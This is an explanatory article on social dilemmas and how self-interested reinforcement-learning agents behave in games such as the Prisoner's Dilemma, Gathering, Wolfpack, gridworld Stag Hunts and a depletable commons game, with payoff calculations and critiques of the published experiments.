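# Social dilemmas and shared resources as tests of self-interested learning agents

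## Social dilemmas, shared resources and learning agents before 2017

In a social dilemma, each party gains by defecting, or fears exploitation if it cooperates, yet all would do better if all cooperated. Fishing fleets that work the same waters and farmers who pump from the same groundwater face this problem. *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, a survey by Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, defines the term a little more broadly, as a situation in which people's decisions depend on one another and choices that are rational for each person can leave the group badly off.

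Computer scientists study these situations with learning agents, programs that begin with no knowledge of a game and adjust their behaviour to the rewards they collect. In most of the experiments the agents are self-interested, which means only that each one learns to maximise its own reward. Such an agent can still learn to cooperate if cooperating earns it more reward. When a group of these agents ruins a shared resource, the incentives or the learning method may be at fault, or the agents may simply play the game badly. These causes are hard to tell apart, but the small games that researchers mostly used before 2017 make it easier, because researchers can list the incentives in a table and work out what a perfectly rational player would do.

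### Greed, fear and three small games

The standard game has two players, who choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call such a game a social dilemma when its payoffs satisfy four conditions:

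- R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S: a player prefers mutual cooperation to cooperating alone.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R, or P > S, or both. The first is greed, the gain from defecting on a cooperator. The second is fear, the loss from cooperating with a defector.

Three games show how greed and fear combine. The payoffs are those that Leibo and colleagues give.

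| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player always does better by defecting, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both players follow this reasoning, each gets 1 instead of the 3 each would get if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

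Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each player would like to hold course while the other swerves, but if the other holds course, swerving (a payoff of 1) is better than crashing (0). In the Stag Hunt, players have no temptation to defect against a cooperating partner. Two hunters can catch a stag together or smaller game separately, and the only reason to choose the smaller game is doubt about the partner. Both hunting the stag and both settling for smaller game are equilibria, so the dilemma is largely a matter of trust.

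### Taking too much and giving too little

Researchers distinguish two kinds of shared benefit in larger groups. A public good, such as a flood defence, benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it, so people are tempted to contribute too little. A common-pool resource is hard to exclude people from, and they are tempted to take too much even though each unit taken leaves less for others.

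The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made a related distinction between appropriation problems, which concern who withdraws how much, and provision problems, which concern who builds and maintains the resource. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) used one game of each kind to study how prompt wording changes language models' choices. In their provision game, four players may each contribute up to 30 tokens. The group gets the good if contributions total at least 60; otherwise, the contributors lose what they gave. A fair share is 15, but a player who doubts the others has reason to contribute less.

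Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, distinguish a renewable resource's stock from its flow. In a fishery, the stock is the fish in the water and the flow is the yield that people can harvest as the fish breed. The size of the flow depends on the state of the stock, so harvesting too much now reduces every later harvest. The harvester keeps the fish, while everyone who uses the fishery shares the damage. According to the standard economic argument, which Perolat and colleagues set out, each user will therefore keep harvesting as long as the gain from one more unit exceeds that user's own share of the damage. A user who recognizes the problem cannot solve it by taking less, because the others will take whatever that user leaves.

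The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this prediction famous in a 1968 essay, *The Tragedy of the Commons*. His example was a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal gets all the proceeds from it but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture fails.

Ostrom collected contrary evidence. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* described pastures, forests and irrigation systems that users had sustained for generations under rules they made themselves. Perolat and colleagues likewise take it as established that human communities often organise themselves to solve such problems. Hardin and Ostrom conflict less than is usually suggested. Hardin's pasture has no rules, whereas many of Ostrom's villagers watched one another and fined those who took more than their share, which changed the payoffs. Her cases don't refute Hardin's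 arithmetic, but they do undercut the assumption that the users of a commons cannot change the game.

### Four players and one resource

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the extraction game that Montero-Porras and colleagues use, which derives from laboratory experiments with people. Each of four players decides once, without seeing the others' choices, how many tokens between 0 and 30 to extract from a common pool. If the group extracts X tokens in total, each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025X, so its value falls as the group takes more and reaches zero at a total of 92.

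Take one player who extracts x while the other three extract Y between them. That player earns

x × (2.3 − 0.025(x + Y)).

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives 2.3 − 0.05x − 0.025Y = 0, or x = 46 − Y/2. This is the player's best reply to the others, within the limit of 30 tokens. If all four players reply this way and take the same amount, then Y = 3x and x = 18.4. The group extracts 73.6, each token yields 0.46, and each player earns about 8.5.

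The group's total income, 2.3X − 0.025X², is highest at X = 46, or 11.5 tokens per player. Each token then pays 1.15 and each player earns about 13.2. At equilibrium, the group earns 36% less than it could.

The loss comes from a cost that the extracting player does not bear. Suppose all four players take 11.5 tokens and one considers taking slightly more. Each extra token earns that player about 0.86, after allowing for the lower price on the player's own tokens. It also lowers the price on the other three players' 34.5 tokens, which reduces their combined earnings by about 0.86. The two amounts cancel for the group, as they must at an optimum, but the player still gains by taking more.

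A player who acts fully on that gain extracts 28.75 tokens, the best reply to three players who take 11.5 each. (The game allows only whole tokens, and extracting 29 earns practically the same.) The deviating player's earnings rise from 13.2 to about 20.7. Each of the others drops to about 8.3, slightly less than they would have earned if everybody had over-extracted from the start.

If the choice is only between the group's optimum and the equilibrium amount, the game turns into a four-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

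| One player's choice | Other three take 11.5 each | Other three take 18.4 each |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 11.5 | 13.2 | 7.3 |
| Takes 18.4 | 18.0 | 8.5 |

Taking more gives a higher payoff in both columns. Greed is 4.8 and fear is about 1.2, so a player gains much more by exploiting others' restraint than it loses by showing restraint among over-extractors. The example has no stock, so a high total lowers the return only in that round, which makes the game much simpler than a fishery.

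### How a learning agent works

The players discussed so far know the rules of the game and calculate what to do. A reinforcement-learning agent starts without knowing the rules. At each step, it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, and it learns by adjusting this policy to get more reward over time.

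Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the default that Leibo and colleagues chose, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, while at γ = 1/3 a reward only two steps away keeps a ninth.

Q-learning is one common method. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows if it takes action a in state s. After each step it corrects that estimate:

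Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The bracketed expression is the difference between the old estimate and what the latest experience suggests, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in each update. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random, since otherwise it might never discover that a neglected action has become worthwhile.

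When several agents share an environment, they play a Markov game, which runs over many steps. Their joint actions change the state of the environment, and each agent gets its own reward. The matrix games above are the special case with a single state. An independent learner learns from its own experience in such a game and treats the other learners as part of the environment. This keeps the computation manageable, but the other agents are also changing their policies, so an action that once earned a high reward may later earn a low one, and the agent cannot represent why. Leibo and colleagues describe this approach as a form of bounded rationality because no agent reasons about how another one learns.

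### The pull towards defection

What would the simplest possible learner do in the Prisoner's Dilemma? Suppose that its whole policy is one number, the probability p that it cooperates, and that its partner cooperates with probability q. Weighting the four outcomes by their chances gives an expected payoff per round of

V = 3pq + 0 × p(1 − q) + 4(1 − p)q + 1 × (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 3q.

The gradient of V with respect to p, meaning the change in the player's payoff for a small increase in its own cooperation, is −1 wherever the two players start and whatever the partner does. A learner that follows this gradient therefore lowers p until it always defects. The partner does the same with q, and each player ends with a payoff of 1. By the formula, each gained 1 by abandoning cooperation and lost 3 when the other abandoned it. An independent learner does not take that loss into account because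 it follows the gradient only with respect to its own cooperation, not the other player's.

For any payoffs, the gradient is q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P). The first term represents greed and the second fear, and in this Prisoner's Dilemma both push cooperation down with equal force. In the Stag Hunt the gradient is 2q − 1, so a learner becomes more cooperative if its partner cooperates more than half the time and less cooperative if its partner cooperates less than half the time. Two learners can therefore end in either equilibrium, depending on where they start. In Chicken the gradient is 1 − 2q, so each learner moves towards the opposite of what the other mostly does, and any small difference between them grows until one always yields and the other never does.

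Mutual defection between simple learners follows from the incentives in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the Stag Hunt it depends more on where the learners start.

### What repetition changes

The calculation assumed that a player's choice today has no effect on what the partner does tomorrow, which is false once the partner remembers earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

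Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates receives 3 in every round, with a discounted value of 3/(1 − γ). A player who always defects receives 4 once and 1 in every round after that, for a value of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3 ≥ 4(1 − γ) + γ, which means γ ≥ 1/3.

The only other policy to check is alternating between defection and cooperation. Its payoffs are 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, worth 4/(1 − γ²) in total, and it too stops beating steady cooperation at γ = 1/3. The threshold is the same because one defection gains 1 now and loses at most 3 in the next round. At γ = 0.99, steady cooperation is worth 300 and steady defection 103.

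Repetition thus makes cooperation rational for a self-interested player with the right partner, but does not guarantee it. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating yields 0 instead of 1 in every round, however patient the player is, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* lists four kinds of symmetric equilibrium among players whose policy depends only on the previous round. The two players both cooperate, both defect, alternate, or use equalizer strategies, which fix the partner's payoff at a set level. A known last round can rule out cooperation, as *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, explains. Both players defect in the final round because their choices can't affect any later round. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so they defect there too, and the same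 reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A tit-for-tat partner rewards cooperation, but two agents that both start learning from scratch have no such partner. Until one of them happens to start responding to the other's behaviour, each faces the same pull of −1 as in the one-shot game. This seems to matter in practice. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) studies gradient learners in repeated games and finds that two selfish learners in a stable pair typically miss the outcome that would be best for the pair. The same selfish rule can reach that outcome in large populations where encounters are brief and learners have some choice of partner.

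The term "non-cooperative" causes some confusion because it has two meanings. In game theory, a non-cooperative game is one in which the players cannot make binding agreements, while in ordinary speech a non-cooperative player is one who defects. Two players who sustain cooperation through tit-for-tat are therefore still playing a non-cooperative game in the first sense. Leibo and colleagues use both senses, the first as a keyword for the kind of game they study and the second for a partner whom a player might fear. When Perolat and colleagues report that models from non-cooperative game theory generally predict failure in the commons, the adjective refers to the absence of enforceable contracts, and the prediction of failure comes from the payoffs.

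### Early experiments with learners

In 1996 it was still unclear whether reinforcement learning could cope with games in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, since most earlier work had dealt with teams or pure opponents. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) had a variety of Q-learning agents play the repeated game against either a fixed tit-for-tat player or another Q-learner. Every agent learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. All of them had difficulty against another learner, which Sandholm and Crites attributed to the partner's constant adaptation and the lack of any built-in knowledge that would favour cooperation.

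They also varied the agents' design. Agents did better when they saw a longer stretch of past moves, stored their estimates in a lookup table instead of a recurrent neural network, or kept exploring for longer. The incentives were the same throughout, so these differences must have come from how the agents learned. The success against tit-for-tat also shows that the agents were competent enough to find a good policy when their partner's strategy stayed fixed.

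The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache reached a more hopeful result in 2002 with a different learning rule, which they adapted from a psychological model of the 1950s. Each player has an aspiration level and becomes more likely to repeat its last action if the payoff exceeds that level, and less likely if it falls short. The adjustment grows with the gap between payoff and aspiration. Players ignore what their partners do or earn. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated the model and explained much of its behaviour.

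With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an aspiration level of 2, mutual defection disappoints both players and makes them more likely to cooperate. One-sided defection makes both more likely to defect, because it satisfies the defector and disappoints the cooperator. On average, these effects balance when each player cooperates with probability 0.37. The balance is temporary because the players occasionally cooperate several times in a row by chance. Each success makes the next more likely, and eventually they cooperate practically for good. With a learning rate of 0.5 and both players starting at a cooperation probability of 0.9, the chance that neither player ever defects is about 44%. Given unlimited time, the model is certain to reach mutual cooperation.

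Pairs can take a very long time to reach stable cooperation when they learn slowly. At a learning rate of 0.5, nearly all of the 1,000 simulated pairs were cooperating almost every time after 512 rounds. At a rate of 1/16, their probability of cooperating was still around 0.37 after more than two million rounds. Each success moves the probabilities only slightly at the lower rate, so the pairs need a much longer lucky streak to reach cooperation. Izquierdo and colleagues also noticed that some of the original simulations had recorded a complete "lock-in" to cooperation, which the model's equations do not allow in a finite number of rounds. They suggest rounding errors as a possible cause.

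Mistakes are more damaging. If players occasionally do the opposite of what they chose, even once in a thousand rounds, a single slip can end a long run of cooperation. A lower aspiration level makes this worse. At 0.5, mutual defection also satisfies both players. Without mistakes, about 70% of pairs settled on cooperation and 30% on defection from a start of 0.9. With mistakes, the simulations suggest that only mutual defection lasts. One accidental defection is enough to end cooperation, while one accidental act of cooperation between defectors lowers the cooperator's payoff and raises the defector's, which reinforces defection in both.

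Although the game's gradient always points towards defection, these learners cooperate because they do not follow it. They repeat actions whose payoffs satisfy them, so a player content with a payoff of 3 does not try for 4. Whether this counts as self-interested learning depends partly on the definition, since the agents respond only to their own payoffs but do not maximise them.

Q-learners do try to maximize their payoff, but they can also cooperate for reasons that have little to do with the incentives. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) traces the effect to correlated estimates. If two agents happen to match each other's choices too often, each mostly sees its cooperation met with cooperation, for a payoff of 3, and its defection met with defection, for a payoff of 1. Cooperation then looks better than defection, even though defecting on a cooperator would have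 earned 4. The agents drift through cycles in which they cooperate most of the time. An observer who saw only their moves could easily mistake this for reciprocity.

Many people learn to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, although most reinforcement-learning models of their behaviour predicted that they would not. Izquierdo and colleagues cite 2001 work by the economists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth, who attributed this failure to the fact that the simulated players could learn only which single move to make, and not a strategy such as tit-for-tat. In a fishery or on a pasture, there may be no single move that counts as cooperating, so in 2017 Leibo and colleagues defined cooperation and defection as properties of whole policies.

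## The first sequential social dilemmas, Gathering and Wolfpack (2017)

Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind had several other reasons for studying whole policies instead of single moves. Real cooperation comes in degrees. People often see what others are starting to do and can respond before either side has finished acting, and they know only part of the situation. Matrix games also make cooperating and defecting equally easy, since each is a single move. In a fishery or a hunt, people have to learn how to carry out a choice while they are still learning which choice benefits them more, and one choice may be much harder to carry out than the other.

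### The two-player definition

Take a Markov game with two players and pick two policies, a cooperative one called π^C and a defecting one called π^D. A player's long-run payoff from a starting state s is the discounted reward it can expect if both players stick to their policies. Pairing the policies in every way gives the four payoffs of a matrix game:

- R(s) is what each player earns when both follow π^C.
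- P(s) is what each earns when both follow π^D.
- S(s) is what a player following π^C earns against π^D.
- T(s) is what a player following π^D earns against π^C.

The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state, these numbers meet the same four conditions that make a matrix game a social dilemma. (A version for larger groups followed in 2018.)

Under the definition, a researcher decides which policies count as cooperative or defecting by choosing a measure of behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and two thresholds. Policies that score below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. Whether a game is a social dilemma therefore depends on how the researcher classifies policies as well as on the game's rules.

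### The rules of the two games

In Gathering, two agents move around a gridworld, a small two-dimensional map of squares, and collect apples worth 1 each. A collected apple reappears after N_apple steps. Each agent can also fire a beam in the direction it is facing, and a rival hit twice disappears from the game for N_tagged steps. Hits earn nothing, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition while the rival is gone. The apples return at the same rate however many the agents take, so the agents cannot destroy the resource by taking too many.

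Leibo and colleagues treated frequent firing as defection. They counted the number of times an agent used its beam and divided it by the time both agents were in play.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. A wolf that captures the prey alone gets r_lone, and if both wolves are within the radius, each gets the larger reward r_team. The larger reward reflects the idea that two wolves can defend a carcass against scavengers. Defection means hunting alone. Leibo and colleagues measured it as 2 minus the average number of wolves present at a capture, which ranges from 0 for a pair that always hunts together to 1 for a pair that never does.

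### What the agents learned

Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q(s, a) from an image instead of looking it up in a table. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. The image showed 16 by 21 squares of the map, mostly those in front of the agent. The agent could step in four directions, turn left or right, fire its beam or stand still. An episode lasted 1,000 steps, and training in Gathering ran for 40 million steps. The agents began by acting entirely at random, and at the end of training one action in ten was still random.

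Agents in Gathering fired more when apples returned slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an agent's firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

A simplified calculation shows why scarcity and long removal times should have this effect. Suppose that each agent collects apples at a steady rate while both are in play, and that hunting down the rival takes k steps, during which the attacker collects nothing. The rival then disappears for N steps, and the attacker's rate rises by a fraction g. If apples are so scarce that one agent could easily collect them all, g is close to 1. If they are so plentiful that each agent already collects them as fast as it can move, g is 0. Comparing the discounted gain with the discounted loss, the attack pays if

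g γ^k (1 − γ^N) > 1 − γ^k.

With k = 10, N = 25 and γ = 0.99, the right side is about 0.096 and the left side about 0.201g, so attacking is worthwhile once g exceeds roughly 0.48. If the rival disappears for only 10 steps, the left side cannot exceed 0.086, so attacking is never worthwhile. The calculation ignores rivals that shoot back, but it suggests that the agents responded fairly sensibly to their incentives.

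As one would expect, the wolves hunted together more often when the team reward was larger relative to the lone reward and when the capture radius was wider. Some pairs found each other first and then went after the prey. In other pairs, a wolf that had found the prey waited for its partner before capturing it.

### From a gridworld to a payoff table

Nobody can list the payoffs of every possible policy in Gathering, so Leibo and colleagues estimated a small part of the table by simulation. The technique is called empirical game-theoretic analysis. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace its earliest published example to a 2001 dissertation by William Walsh, who simulated bidding strategies in a supply-chain game and looked for equilibria among them. Researchers later applied it to auctions, poker and trading competitions. In Gathering the procedure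 went as follows:

1. Train pairs of agents under different conditions, some with plentiful apples and short removal times, others with scarce apples and long removal times.
2. Put the peaceful policies from the first kind of environment into the cooperating set and the aggressive policies from the second kind into the defecting set.
3. Draw a cooperating and a defecting policy for each player, and let them play one another for an episode in every combination.
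4. Enter the rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two table, and repeat with new draws until the averages settle.
5. Check whether the averages satisfy the conditions for a social dilemma. T − R measures greed and P − S measures fear.

The researchers repeated the matching at each combination of apple respawn time and removal time. Most of the Gathering tables that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove the rival and take all the apples. Fear arose because a peaceful agent never got time alone with the apples when its rival was aggressive, whereas two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, so each got some.

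For Wolfpack, the cooperating policies came from environments with a high team reward and a wide capture radius, and the defecting policies from environments with low values of both. Depending on the settings, the payoff tables included Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken games and Stag Hunts. Leibo and colleagues say their main result is that both games yield Prisoner's Dilemmas, which overstates the case for Wolfpack. Their larger argument is that agents can find cooperation much easier to learn in one game than in the other, even when the two share a payoff structure. This argument still holds, because only some versions of the games have to share that structure.

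### Patience, memory and network size

The evidence for that argument came from changing the agents while leaving the games alone.

| Change to the agents | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More patience (higher γ) | more defection | more defection |
| Larger memory of past experience | less defection | less defection |
| Larger neural network | more defection | less defection |

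Patience made agents more likely to learn to attack in Gathering, although it is known for supporting cooperation in repeated games. A patient agent cares more about any delayed reward, and in Gathering the delayed reward comes from getting rid of the rival. In the calculation above, with γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99, a 10-step attack isn't worthwhile however long the rival stays away. Leibo and colleagues give the same explanation, and add that even patient agents did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant.

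Patience favours cooperation when cooperating brings the later reward. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), Q-learners whose reputations affect how they fare cooperated much more at higher discount factors. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) points out that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even a partner who always cooperates gives a patient agent no reason to do the same. None of this quite explains Wolfpack, where a wolf that waits for its partner gives up an immediate reward for a larger one later, so one might expect patient wolves to cooperate more. Leibo and colleagues' explanation covers only Gathering.

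Each network trains on a memory of recent experience, which held either 100,000 or a million steps. A larger memory gives an agent more examples of its partner's behaviour. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering this helped agents to dodge the beam more than to aim it. In Wolfpack it gave the wolves more opportunity to learn to hunt together.

Larger networks led to more defection in Gathering and more cooperation in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of each behaviour, since a larger network makes the more demanding one easier to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival, but hitting a moving rival twice requires tracking and aiming. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is the simple policy and joint hunting requires coordination. A Prisoner's Dilemma table omits this difference because it lists only the payoffs of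 each choice, not how hard each choice is to carry out.

This reading is plausible, but it rests on two games and two network sizes, and Leibo and colleagues did not measure difficulty separately. A more direct test would make the beam wider and see whether small networks then fire as much as large ones. If the reading is right, some of the peace between small networks in Gathering was incompetence: the agents had the same incentive to attack as larger networks but were worse at learning how. (The question of whether more capable agents cooperate more has since returned with language models.)

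In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a plain-language account of the work, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) liken the trained agents to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. The research paper makes a narrower claim, that the agents model only the part of cooperation that arises from habit. This claim fits the memory and network effects better, since a perfectly rational player's choices would not depend on the size of its training memory.

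### How much the payoff tables can show

Beam use is only a rough proxy for defection. An agent that fires in self-defence can fire as often as one that attacks first, and an agent that fires constantly and misses uses the beam more than one that removes its rival with two good shots. Random exploration also adds accidental shots, about one every 80 steps with eight available actions and one action in ten chosen at random.

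A low score doesn't mean that the agents use the apples well, either. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs for a ten-agent version of Gathering. The best programs collected 4.59 apples per step for the group, while a simple hand-written program that always walked to the nearest apple and never fired collected 1.29. The better programs divided the map into territories among the agents. All ten agents ran the same code, so the experiment doesn't test self-interest, but it shows that a peaceful group can still leave most of the available apples uncollected.

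The definition calls for sorting policies into cooperative and defecting sets by thresholds on behaviour, but in the experiments Leibo and colleagues sorted them by training environment. A policy that learned among plentiful apples then had to play where apples were scarce. If it earned little there, that may have been partly because the conditions were unfamiliar, and not only because its rival defected.

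Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) objected in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* that producing policies by altering the environment requires a thorough understanding of the game and access to its code. They changed the agents' rewards instead. Each agent learned to maximise its own reward plus the other agent's reward multiplied by a weight, which was 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for an agent that valued both rewards equally. Wang and colleagues then blended cooperative and defecting policies to get intermediate degrees of cooperation. They treat these degrees only as a ranking, so a policy at 0.6 is more cooperative than one at 0.3, but not twice as cooperative.

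Language models can be prompted to act as cooperators or defectors, which avoids training the two sets of policies in different environments. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) uses GPT-6-Luna for both roles in groups of five and changes only the role description in the prompt. But the payoffs depend on how the model responds to that description, so a different prompt or model could produce a different payoff table for the same game.

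Matching policies from separate training runs can also distort the payoffs. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained several pairs of independent learners on the same game, changing only the random seed, and then swapped their partners. In a laser-tag game, where agents earned points by hitting each other, the swap reduced their reward by 34% on the smallest map and 72% on the largest. In a version of Gathering without tagging, it reduced their reward by only 0.3%. The original Gathering has both apples and tagging. Its estimate of what two peaceful agents earn is therefore probably sound, but its estimates involving aggressive agents are more doubtful, because aim and evasion may depend on familiarity with a particular rival.

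The most basic limitation is that a two-by-two table leaves out nearly every policy. Wellman and colleagues stress that an empirical game usually covers only some of the possible strategies and that its payoffs contain sampling error. In the full method, researchers analyse the first table, then look for strategies that would do well against those already in it and add them. Leibo and colleagues stopped at two kinds of policy, neither of which includes an agent that gathers peacefully until somebody hits it and then hits back. The published tables cannot rule out that such an agent would make cooperation stable in Gathering, as tit-for-tat can in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

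### Stag Hunts on a grid

Researchers still use the matrix games to label gridworlds. *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of test environments, lists Coins as a Prisoner's Dilemma, Mushrooms as a game of Chicken and Coop Mining as a Stag Hunt. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024), Yasir, Howes and colleagues tested how well such labels predict what agents will learn. They built eight gridworld Stag Hunts with identical rewards, adapting a game used in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017).

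Two agents share a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. If both reach the stag's square together, each gets a reward of 25. An agent that meets the stag alone gets −1, and a plant is worth 2. The episode ends once both agents have received a reward. The game has eight versions, which differ in whether the agents start in fixed or random places, whether the stag starts in a fixed or random place, and whether the stag moves towards the nearest agent or at random. In each version, Yasir and colleagues trained five pairs of independent learners for four million steps.

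In five versions, the agents learned to hunt together most of the time. In the other three, they almost always foraged and earned a combined reward of about 4 instead of the 50 available from hunting. The stag moved at random in all three of these versions.

Yasir and colleagues conclude that complexity pushes agents towards the worse equilibrium, but their results fit that description only loosely. Agents ended up foraging when only the stag's movement was random, yet they learned to hunt when both starting positions were random and the stag approached them. A randomly moving stag seems to be the main obstacle to hunting, although agents still hunted in one of the four versions that had it.

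The three failures were not due to hunting being impossible. Yasir and colleagues first trained agents in a modified game in which plants were worth nothing and every step cost 0.5, and then returned them to the original rewards. These agents kept hunting often enough to earn far more than foragers. With both kinds of policy available, Yasir and colleagues could build payoff tables by Leibo and colleagues' method. The first player's average rewards in the version where only the stag's movement was random were:

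| First player's policy | Partner trained to hunt | Partner that learned to forage |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to hunt | 15.29 | 0.49 |
| Learned to forage | 2.02 | 1.98 |

This is a Stag Hunt with no greed and a fear of about 1.5. The fear is small next to the possible gain, so by these figures hunting is the better policy once the chance of meeting another hunter exceeds about 10%. Hunting is also risk-dominant under the standard definition for a game like this, which picks the choice that does better against a partner equally likely to hunt or forage. With rewards of 25, 2 and −1, hunting earns 12 on average against 2 for foraging. Yasir and colleagues instead call mutual foraging the "risk-dominant" equilibrium because it avoids the danger of hunting alone.

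Another experiment by Yasir and colleagues makes fear an even less likely explanation. They trained a single policy to control both agents and maximise their combined reward. A single controller has no partner to distrust, yet it also earned little in the same three versions. Training the independent learners for twelve times as long and searching for better learning settings did not help them in those versions either. The most likely explanation is that two untrained agents rarely reach a randomly wandering stag together, so they learn to rely on plants before they discover how much reward hunting can bring. Someone who saw only the payoff table and the foraging would probably have blamed mistrust.

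Newer gridworlds have maps that make the better option harder to find. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses a nine-by-nine Stag Hunt with hares near the starting points and stags in the corners. To catch a stag, an agent must learn a longer route as well as rely on its partner.

Agents can also be made more cautious, which has different effects in different dilemmas. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) describes a five-by-five game with the incentives of Chicken, in which defecting against a cooperator earns a reward of 3, mutual cooperation earns 2 and mutual defection earns nothing. With ordinary reward-maximising agents, the game has two equilibria, and in each one agent exploits the other. When both agents were trained to expect a hostile partner, they cooperated to avoid the risk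 of getting nothing. In a Stag Hunt, the same caution would favour foraging over hunting together.

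## Depletion and exclusion in the commons game (2017)

Agents in Gathering cannot exhaust the apples. Perolat and colleagues, including several of the Gathering researchers, designed a commons game in which agents can. Apples in this game grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that has lost all its apples stays bare until the game resets.

### The rules

Twelve agents move around a large gridworld and collect apples. Each agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to each side. The actions are the same as in Gathering, but a single hit from the beam removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. Hitting an agent still earns no reward. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the map returns to its initial state.

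The agents are independent deep Q-learners with the same small networks, discount factor and shrinking share of random moves as in Gathering.

Apples grow only in certain places. The chance that an empty place gets a new apple depends on how many apples lie within two squares of it. If that number stays the same, the average wait for a new apple is 1 divided by that chance.

| Apples nearby | Chance per step | Average wait |
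|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| more than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |

### What the last apple is worth

In an isolated patch with five growing places in the shape of a plus sign, all five are within two squares of one another. If the harvesters always leave three apples, the two empty places each have a 0.05 chance of refilling per step, so the patch yields 0.1 apples per step, or about 100 per episode. If they always leave only one apple, the four empty places each have a 0.01 chance of refilling per step, which yields about 40 apples per episode. If they strip the patch at once, they get five apples in total.

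Suppose one apple is left. An agent that takes it gets a reward of 1. A lone agent could instead wait until the patch has three apples again and then collect only what regrows. At a discount factor of 0.99, this plan is worth about 6, so the agent should leave the apple.

If twelve agents followed the same plan and shared the harvest equally, each would get only about half an apple. Each would therefore do better by taking the whole apple now, even if it could count on the other eleven to hold back. If another agent is about to take the apple anyway, holding back earns nothing. The taker gains about half an apple compared with sharing, while the group loses about five. By these figures, which ignore walking time and the end of the episode, taking the last apple is the better choice for each agent once six or more share the patch.

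### Four measures of the group

Perolat and colleagues tracked four quantities, each averaged over episodes. In the formulas below, N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps in an episode, and Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i.

- **Efficiency:** U = (Σᵢ Rᵢ) / T, the number of apples the group collects per step.
- **Equality:** E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It equals 1 if all agents collect the same amount and 1/N if one agent collects everything.
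- **Sustainability:** S = (Σᵢ tᵢ) / N, where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i collects its apples.
- **Peace:** P = (NT − total steps that agents spend removed from the game) / T, the average number of agents in play.

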